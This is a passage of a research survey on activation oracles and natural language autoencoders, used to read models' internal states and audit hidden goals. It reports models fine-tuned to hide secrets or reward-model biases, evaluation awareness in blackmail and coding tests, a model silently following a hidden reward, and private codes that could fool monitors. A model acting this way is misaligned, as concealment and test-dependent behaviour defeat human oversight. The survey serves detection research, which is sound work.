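That division of labour seems right, because a misleading feature does limited harm if someone tests it before relying on it. Missing features are a more serious problem for discovery. An auditor who finds no feature for a hidden goal in a dictionary can't conclude that the model has no such goal, since a search for London's boroughs would have missed about 40% of them.

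## Activation oracles: models trained to answer questions about activations

Researchers can feed an activation into a language model and ask about it in plain English, instead of breaking it down with a fixed dictionary.

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, use a model to describe activations without any extra training. A researcher runs some text through the target model, copies the activation at one token, and inserts it into a second run of the model on a prompt such as "What is the name of the city?" She treats the reply as a description of the activation. The activation fits because residual stream vectors have the same length at every layer. But the model was never trained to interpret activations copied from another run, and the results are poor. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several methods could recover the gist and one detail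 of short texts from only the activation at the last token. On Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes scored 0.03 out of 1 and SelfIE scored 0.12, while two trained explainers scored 0.42 and 0.48.

The higher of those two scores belongs to LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. They fine-tuned a language model on triples of an activation, a question and an answer. The activations come from conversations in which the target model has been told to behave in some way, such as formally or like a pirate. For a formal assistant, the question might be "What is the assistant's tone?" and the answer "Formal and professional". The explainer sees the activations *h* and the question *q*, and training makes each token *y* of the right answer more probable:

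*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *h*, *q*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Training an activation oracle is ordinary fine-tuning with activations added to the prompt. The oracle works like a probe, but the question specifies which property to look for, so researchers don't need to train a new probe for each property.

### A million training examples

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, asked whether such a model could answer questions very unlike its training questions. Their oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trainable weights. Its prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then a placeholder token for each activation, then the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation *v* to the oracle's own vector *h* at the matching placeholder:

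*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it to *h*. If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). The result is the same if *v* is (0, 2), so the oracle receives the direction of the activation but not its size. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing *h* with *v*, as LatentQA does, but the vectors at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

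They trained the oracle on three kinds of data:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle must do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens just before or after the activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, as in "Is this statement true?" |
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answer questions about the instructions the target model received |

The first task needs no labels, so researchers can make as much data for it as they like. The full dataset has about 65 million tokens, and training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B took about 10 hours on one graphics processor.

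### Models with something to hide

The main tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. In one, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B each had a secret word, such as "moon", which they would hint at but never write. Karvonen and colleagues asked each copy for its word, collected the activations from that request, and asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method using the model's internals, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from the middle of the network.

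An oracle's performance also depends heavily on which activations it receives. An oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions improved from 4.4% to 21.6% when it received the activation at a single well-chosen token instead of the activations from the whole request. An auditor who didn't already know the secret would have no obvious way to choose that token.

The other results were mixed. On models that hide a belief about the user's gender, the oracle answered correctly about 97% of the time. On a version of Llama 3.3 70B that follows encoded instructions without revealing them, it recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. But according to Anthropic's summary of the work, a method that doesn't use the activations did better. In that method, the model completes a new user message that starts with words like "The secret is".

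In the last test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same harmless prompt, and an AI agent used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. The agent scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent identified the topic, while a higher score means it also noticed that something was wrong with the model. Five of the six models behaved almost normally outside their topic.

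More varied training data generally helped. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle trained on all three kinds of data did best. Some of that gain could come from having more examples, so the researchers also compared two oracles trained on 400,000 examples each. The one whose data included context prediction did better on most measures, although its data contained far fewer questions and answers. The oracle trained on the full million examples did best.

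### Answers from a short list of concepts

An oracle's answer comes with no account of what it rests on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, added one by splitting the explainer in two. An encoder turns each activation *a* into a short list of concepts, and a decoder has to answer from the list:

*a′* = *W*_emb TopK(*W*_enc *a* + *b*)

The first half works like a TopK sparse autoencoder. It has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts and keeps 16 of them for each token. *W*_emb turns those 16 back into a vector, which goes into the decoder, a copy of the target model with some extra trained weights.

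The encoder lists 16 concepts without access to the question, so it can't tailor the list to a particular answer. The decoder then answers the question using the list but not the original activation, so a person can check its answer against the concepts, which an automated procedure has labeled.

Huang and colleagues first trained an encoder and a decoder together on 48-token pieces of web text. Llama 3.1 8B processed the first 32 tokens, the encoder received Llama's activations on tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder had to predict the last 16 tokens. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married.

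The bottleneck helped on some tests and hurt on others. In one test, researchers tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the trick presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful act 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. On a more complicated trick, removing the bottleneck after training more than tripled the decoder's success, so the 16 concepts had left out important information.

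In another test, Llama's prompt included a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. When asked directly how it got the answer, Llama tended to invent a clever method. The decoder without its bottleneck was best at revealing the shortcut, with a LatentQA model close behind. However, an explainer that merely recovered the prompt from the activations would also have found the shortcut. A fairer test was to add a concept's direction to Llama's activations on the message "Hi.", which contains no clue to the concept. The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself did.

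The list of active concepts is most useful for checking surprising answers. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the label of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts. That label also included full stops and "references to future events", so it only weakly supports the decoder's answers. The evidence is better for the decoder's answers about Llama's mistake of calling 9.11 larger than 9.9. Those answers mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such comparisons, and concepts for dates were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier work had shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error.

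The encoder was less successful as a dictionary of concepts. Its concepts stopped becoming easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens of training, and ordinary sparse autoencoders that kept 50 features per token overtook it.

### Could the explainer answer from the text alone?

An explainer may only be recovering the input text and answering from that and its own general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of tests of this possibility. "Privileged" information is information available only by looking inside the model.

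They began with six sets of factual questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate explainers, such as which currency a country uses. They gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model, along with the input text and no activations. These are the average scores:

| Target model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

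The activations added nothing, so success on these questions says little about the target model.

Next, they checked whether an explainer could recover the input text from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from Llama's layer-15 activations, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy also averaged 0.64.

The third test used facts that the explainer couldn't know. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on biographies of imaginary people, then gave it a prompt that did not state the facts and asked the explainer about the person. In the first version, the facts fit the stereotypes that go with each name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, both the people and the facts were made up. The scores for country of origin show the pattern:

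| Facts about the people | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The explainers' answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled facts the target model had learned. They seem to have recovered the name and guessed the facts from it.

Li and colleagues then reversed the test by training the explainer, but not the target model, on the invented facts. A faithful explainer should now fail every question, because the target model's activations can't contain facts that the model never learned. The LatentQA explainer got between 12% and 45% right, depending on the question. This is the most damaging result, because the explainer was attributing its own knowledge to the target model.

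The zeros in the third test are harder to interpret, because the activations may have contained little for an oracle to read. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test with shuffled facts. Their fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people, but only about 55% of the same questions in yes-or-no form, where guessing gives 50%. Even so, their oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

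Anthropic's summary describes a related concern, that an oracle may infer something the model did not. A model may represent several facts about a user without concluding from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality could draw that conclusion itself. Researchers had the same problem with powerful grammar probes, but an oracle is a whole language model and can infer far more.

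### Secrets held only in the weights

The secret-word test is the best reply to Li and colleagues, because the text doesn't contain the answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, repeated it on a larger scale, with four oracles and 6,000 trials each. They used the same requests for all 20 secret words, so without the activations the oracle's input would be identical whatever the word was, and no method could be right more than one time in 20.

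| Oracle for | Free answer | Choice from the 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% |

All of these are far above 5%, so the oracles read something that isn't in the prompt. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' results, because every oracle had already learned the word "moon", while their invented facts required an explainer to produce names it had never been trained on. An oracle may be able to recognise familiar concepts in another model's activations but not learn new ones from them. The test also shows only that oracles can read internal information. An auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular answer came from the activations or from a guess.

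It also does not show that the target model uses what the oracle finds. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) therefore describes its explainer's output as a readout, not a causal explanation.

The two columns differ because the oracle often fails to put into words what it has extracted from the activation. Almost every wrong free answer named none of the 20 words and was instead "secret", "password" or blank. When forced to choose on these same trials, the oracle picked the right word between a third and half of the time. An oracle's failure to name something is therefore poor evidence that the activation doesn't represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

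### Vague answers and false confidence

Researchers who tried the released oracles on safety tasks were often disappointed. Torrielli and colleagues cite a study that found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list invented details and vagueness as the main complaints, and attribute some of both problems to the LatentQA training questions. If the activations don't contain the answer to a question, the oracle can reduce its training loss only by guessing or answering vaguely.

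An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help identify its correct answers. When Torrielli and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, the Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question repeatedly works better. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers to each secret-word question and kept only the questions on which at least eight answers agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left answers to only 19.4% of the questions. If an auditor can list the possible answers beforehand, which isn't possible when looking for an unknown hidden goal, the oracle can score each one. The more confident half of its choices were right at least 90% of the time.

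Small choices in wording and scoring can change an oracle's results a lot, and so can the choice of layer. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activation contains. On a test for flattery, this gave the original oracle an accuracy of 50%, so it appeared to do no better than chance. When Bauer and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". It presents the two options in both orders and averages the results, to cancel any preference for the option that comes last. Torrielli and colleagues' Qwen3.6 oracle found the secret word 41% of the time using activations from three-quarters of the way through the network, but only 6% using those from halfway.

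### Better questions and other readers

Bauer and colleagues tried to fix the training data. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that part. They also took the context-prediction data from the target model's own writing, gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the injected activations.

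Together, these changes raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions made the largest difference. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, while the score for being specific rose from 0.076 to only 0.205. One test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. This is a good way to detect an oracle that only recovers the nearby words, and the new oracle did substantially better on it.

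Bauer and colleagues still describe the gains in capability as marginal. When they trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. In one experiment, a model trained to use the preceding text instead of the activations did about as well as the oracle, though they don't trust this comparison enough to rely on it. They expect training by reconstruction, the method behind natural language autoencoders, to be a better foundation than predicting nearby tokens. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes another recipe, which feeds activations from every layer of the target model into the matching layer of the oracle.

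Using a different model as the explainer would let a small model read a large one. Li and colleagues found that existing methods did this badly. With LatentQA, Ministral answered at most 20% of questions correctly on any of six factual question sets when it read Llama's activations, while Llama answered 41% to 84% correctly when it read its own. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* adds an adapter, a small trained network that translates activations from one layer of one model into vectors the explainer can read. The adapter first learns to recover the input text, then trains together with the explainer on questions and answers. With this method, the small model Qwen3-4B could describe activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models with up to 34 billion parameters. Its answers about Llama 3.1 8B were nearly as close to the reference answers as those of a Llama explainer, scoring 0.369 against 0.379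 on a measure of similarity in meaning.

The researchers also tested the trained explainer without the activations. It still did much better than an untrained one on classification questions, but it did poorly on questions about specific facts. Much of an explainer's classification score may therefore come from learning what answers usually look like.

Zhao and colleagues went furthest in trying to stop explainers from making things up. Their first model, the inverter, turns an activation into text without being given a question. A second model answers questions from that text alone, so a person can read everything the answer is based on. To train the inverter further, they sampled eight reconstructions of each text, scored them on whether they preserved the gist, a detail, and the names and numbers, and made the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. With Qwen3-4B as the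 inverter for Llama's activations, this extra training raised the score for gist and detail from 0.39 to 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method.

They also tested the method on one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, which were unlike its training texts. Earlier explainers gave a false name for 87% to 99% of the patients. The new method did so for 10%, but it gave the correct name for only 3%, compared with up to 9% for the earlier explainers. It mostly left names out, which is much safer than giving false ones. However, the extra training made it worse at identifying the patient's sex. It was correct only 70% of the time, no better than guessing without the activation, while the earlier explainers were almost always right.

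This design also has the limitation that Li and colleagues criticized. Training rewards the inverter for matching the source text, so it does not encourage the inverter to write a secret word that the target model encodes but the text does not contain.

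## Natural language autoencoders: descriptions graded by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to reproduce an activation instead of the source text. One language model describes the activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description's grade. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Unlike an activation oracle, an NLA needs no training questions with known answers, and learns mostly from many activations.

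### From activation to text and back

Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation *h* in the place where the vector for a word would normally go. It writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads *z*, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate *ĥ* of the original. Training adjusts both models to minimise the squared error, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

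*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each squared error is 0.18, so the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64.

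The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since the target for each description is the activation it came from. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, because a gradient can't pass back through a choice of words. It writes descriptions, the reconstructor's error scores them, and training makes those with lower error more likely.

This doesn't work without initial training, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and at first writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning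 then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The two models could converge on gibberish that only they can decode, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text did become garbled while the FVE kept rising. The summaries give the verbalizer an initial readable style, and a KL divergence penalty discourages it from moving far from the word probabilities it had after the warm start. The length limit also stops it from copying out a long input, though it sometimes quotes whole sentences.

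To check the descriptions for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Rhymes, rewards and unexpected Russian

The case studies are more persuasive than the FVE because each includes a check that doesn't depend on the NLA's own score. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had started the next, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model was already planning its rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues had previously found this kind of planning in an earlier Claude model using other methods.

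Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude along the difference:

Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original)

*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When the steering strength *α* was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

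The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made Claude more likely to write about mice. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt showed Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention it. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and steered along the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Steering along a random direction had less effect.

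Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures what Claude believes about its situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) suggests a weaker reading, that the steering may act like a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. In that case, the state affects the choice but need not be a belief. The behavior is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

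The best case study led to something outside the network that anyone with access could check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and Claude later answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". In all five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before Claude used it and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

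Claude seemed to be guessing the user's native language from very little evidence. This suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

In another case, a user asked Claude to work out a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy, but not that it had planned to deceive.

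### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Developers put models through staged scenarios before release, such as one where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. If the model suspects a test, its good behavior is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the transcript if a language model judged that at least one description referred to a test.

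They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and Claude never voiced suspicion on seven of those ten. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. It was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

The comparison with ordinary use is essential because checking 50 descriptions per transcript creates many opportunities for a false alarm. If the checker wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of all transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

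No one can directly check what Claude believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion. Steering Claude toward or away from awareness of testing raised or lowered the rate, as expected. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences could be noise.

These results show that the descriptions track something about tests. Šekrst and Geld object that a state encoding only how artificial a prompt looks, or that it has the format of a benchmark, would respond in the same way. This seems a real problem for the coding result, because one of the flagged descriptions refers to a problem's SWE-bench format, and a model can recognise a familiar format without suspecting that anyone is examining its conduct.

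The rates also aren't probabilities. In the blackmail scenario, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude stated its suspicion, partly because 50 tokens cover little of a response that runs to thousands. Even tokens right next to Claude's stated suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

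### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Anthropic researchers had earlier trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study had supposedly found 52 biases in the reward models that grade AI systems during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The model was a useful test for auditing methods because the researchers knew what an audit should find.

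Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the agent had to establish in its report that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools, including a sparse autoencoder. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found the habit labelled as a known bias of reward models.

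This is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The choice of layer mattered too. The researchers trained this NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When the agents could search only the pretraining documents, they found the fictional study almost at once, and the NLA added nothing.

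The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights already held what that model had learned from the invented documents. Li and colleagues had shown that explainers can report their own knowledge as the target model's. A mention of the Oxford study therefore doesn't prove that that particular activation encoded the study. This may not matter much for an audit, because the knowledge is in the model either way.

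### What the score depends on

NLAs also make many false but easily checked claims about the model's input text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, report that 64% of that NLA's claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of its claims about named people, places or things and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

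If reconstruction rewarded truth, false claims should gradually disappear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that reconstruction weakly favoured true claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

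Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this claim by claim on a publicly released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. A language model changed one specific claim in a description to a false alternative and left everything else alone. If the reconstruction got noticeably worse, the claim counted as grounded. The score here was not FVE but a rescaled cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations:

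*r* = (cos(*ĥ*, *h*) − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *c* is the average similarity for mismatched pairs, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original descriptions scored 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% were grounded if a drop of more than 0.05 counted as noticeable, and 4.2% if a drop of 0.02 was enough.

That figure is a lower bound. In a control test, the reconstructor picked up a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. NLA descriptions also tend to repeat themselves, as the rabbit example shows, so changing one mention may do little while others remain. But Dingeto's other tests also suggest that the score depends mainly on the general subject:

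| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide the words that carry the content | 0.04 |

Many of the details may not have been available in the activations. After correcting for chance, a probe on the same activations recovered specific facts only about 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the gist. A verbalizer that has learned to write specific, confident paragraphs will fill in the missing details.

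Zhang and Turner found an even wider gap between reconstruction and truth. They trained two NLAs on Qwen 2.5 7B that differed only in the summaries used in the warm start. For one they used the normal prompt, and for the other they told Claude to make every statement false. For example, the false summary of a passage about Latin American textile art placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages.

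| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims that fit the text, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims that fit the text, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

So an NLA can reconstruct activations almost as well while nearly everything it writes is wrong. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less accurate. These NLAs are small and were trained on a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. The Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61. The NLA with the higher FVE therefore isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

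This is partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to make everything up. Most of the reconstruction accuracy comes from the last paragraph of a description, which deals with that word. When Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on summaries cut down to that paragraph, it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have helped, if they varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn.

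Reinforcement learning removes some faults from the summaries. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. Because the sentence never changed, it used up tokens without carrying any information about the activation. This shows that the training removes useless statements, but not that it removes false ones.

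### False words that carry information

A false word can help the reconstructor. Dingeto studied this by training small transformers on stories built from a template, so the true content of every activation was known. Each story named a person, a place and an object before the point where the verbalizer read the activation, and an activity and a found object after it. In one story, Mia was in the forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The description put her at the market with a mirror, painting and then finding a shell, but it still scored 0.94.

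| Word in the description | Word in the story | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor depended on three false words and hardly at all on the only true word. "Paint" is especially strange, because the story hadn't reached the activity yet, so the activation couldn't contain it. Dingeto calls such words private codes. The verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together, so "paint" can become a signal between them for something else.

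Private codes appeared in all five standard training runs. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbalizer, the share of coded words that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true words kept their effect. Dingeto proposes retraining the target model so that chosen facts stay easy to read.

It's less clear how common such codes are in full-sized NLAs. Paraphrasing should break a code that depends on particular words, but it did little damage to Anthropic's NLAs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructors of two released NLAs to distinguish the true account of a conversation from false ones. On Qwen's descriptions, a reconstructor from a different NLA did as well as Qwen's own. On Gemma's, Gemma's own reconstructor did about 12 percentage points better, but only when the true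 account kept its original wording. Codes therefore seem to be a real but limited problem in these NLAs, and can't account for most of their false claims.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the grading would be inadequate even without private codes, because a description can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it without correctly explaining what the activation does. They imagine a state described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The list of words may be enough to identify the state. If so, the score would stay the same if the clause about softening bad news were deleted, and might stay the same if that clause were replaced with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

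Their other example comes from the Dallas prompt that Lindsey and colleagues studied. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. The two descriptions would score equally if the reconstructor needed only "Texas". An intervention could test the explanation, which predicts what should happen when someone replaces Texas with California.

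The words about purpose do affect the reconstruction, since changing "reward" to "penalty" in the steering experiment changed what Claude did. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that a word raises the reconstruction score by moving the rebuilt vector closer to the original, whether or not the word is true. It was the steering experiment, not the score, that tested the explanation. They are right, and their point also applies to the deletion results, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input text and so tested none about what the model was thinking.

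Denamganaï proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a description means what it seems to mean. Any consistent relabelling of the text leaves the score unchanged if the reconstructor reverses it. For example, if a verbalizer swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" in every description, and its reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation, every score would stay the same, but people reading the descriptions would get the opposite impression of the model.

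Denamganaï then measured how much a reader can learn from the descriptions, using about 95 conversations for each of two models, Qwen and Gemma. A language model read a description and tried to pick the correct short account of the conversation. The baseline was its accuracy when given a description of a different conversation, and the score was the share of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy that the right description closed. When the wrong accounts came from other conversations, Qwen's descriptions closed 73% of the gap. When the wrong accounts were copies of the correct one with one or two details changed, Qwen's descriptions closed only 12% and Gemma's about 25%. Reading the conversation itself closed over 90%.

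An overseer could just read the conversation in those cases, so Denamganaï also tested something that can't be determined from the text alone. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a separate run without the hint showed whether it had changed the answer. On one set of questions, a simple probe of the activation just before the answer could detect whether the hint had made the difference, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma. None of the 465 Qwen descriptions or 630 Gemma descriptions at that point mentioned a hint, so someone reading them would have missed its effect, though descriptions at other tokens might have mentioned it.

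### Warnings, repairs and longer training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They warn that the verbalizer may infer things the activation doesn't encode, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given statement. They advise looking for themes that recur across tokens instead of trusting single claims, and using the descriptions to form hypotheses for other methods to test. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works least well where people most want an NLA, since there may be no other test for a hidden aim or an unspoken suspicion. This is a fair criticism of treating NLA text as a reliable report, but it has less force against using the text as a source of leads, as in the Russian case, where a wrong description would only have led the researchers to a fruitless search.

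Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to build tests closer to what an auditor needs. Mossing had also worked on the original method. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language or age group, or when a book was written. With almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. A summary of the text shouldn't make the model more accurate than the text does. The verbalizer may be drawing some of these conclusions itself, but the result suggests that NLAs can bring out information that a model holds and can't readily report.

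They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted mix of activations from earlier tokens. In the last 50 training steps, a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The new NLA beat the standard one on most tests, and its claims were substantially more accurate. But when they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by using vague phrases such as "likely university setting".

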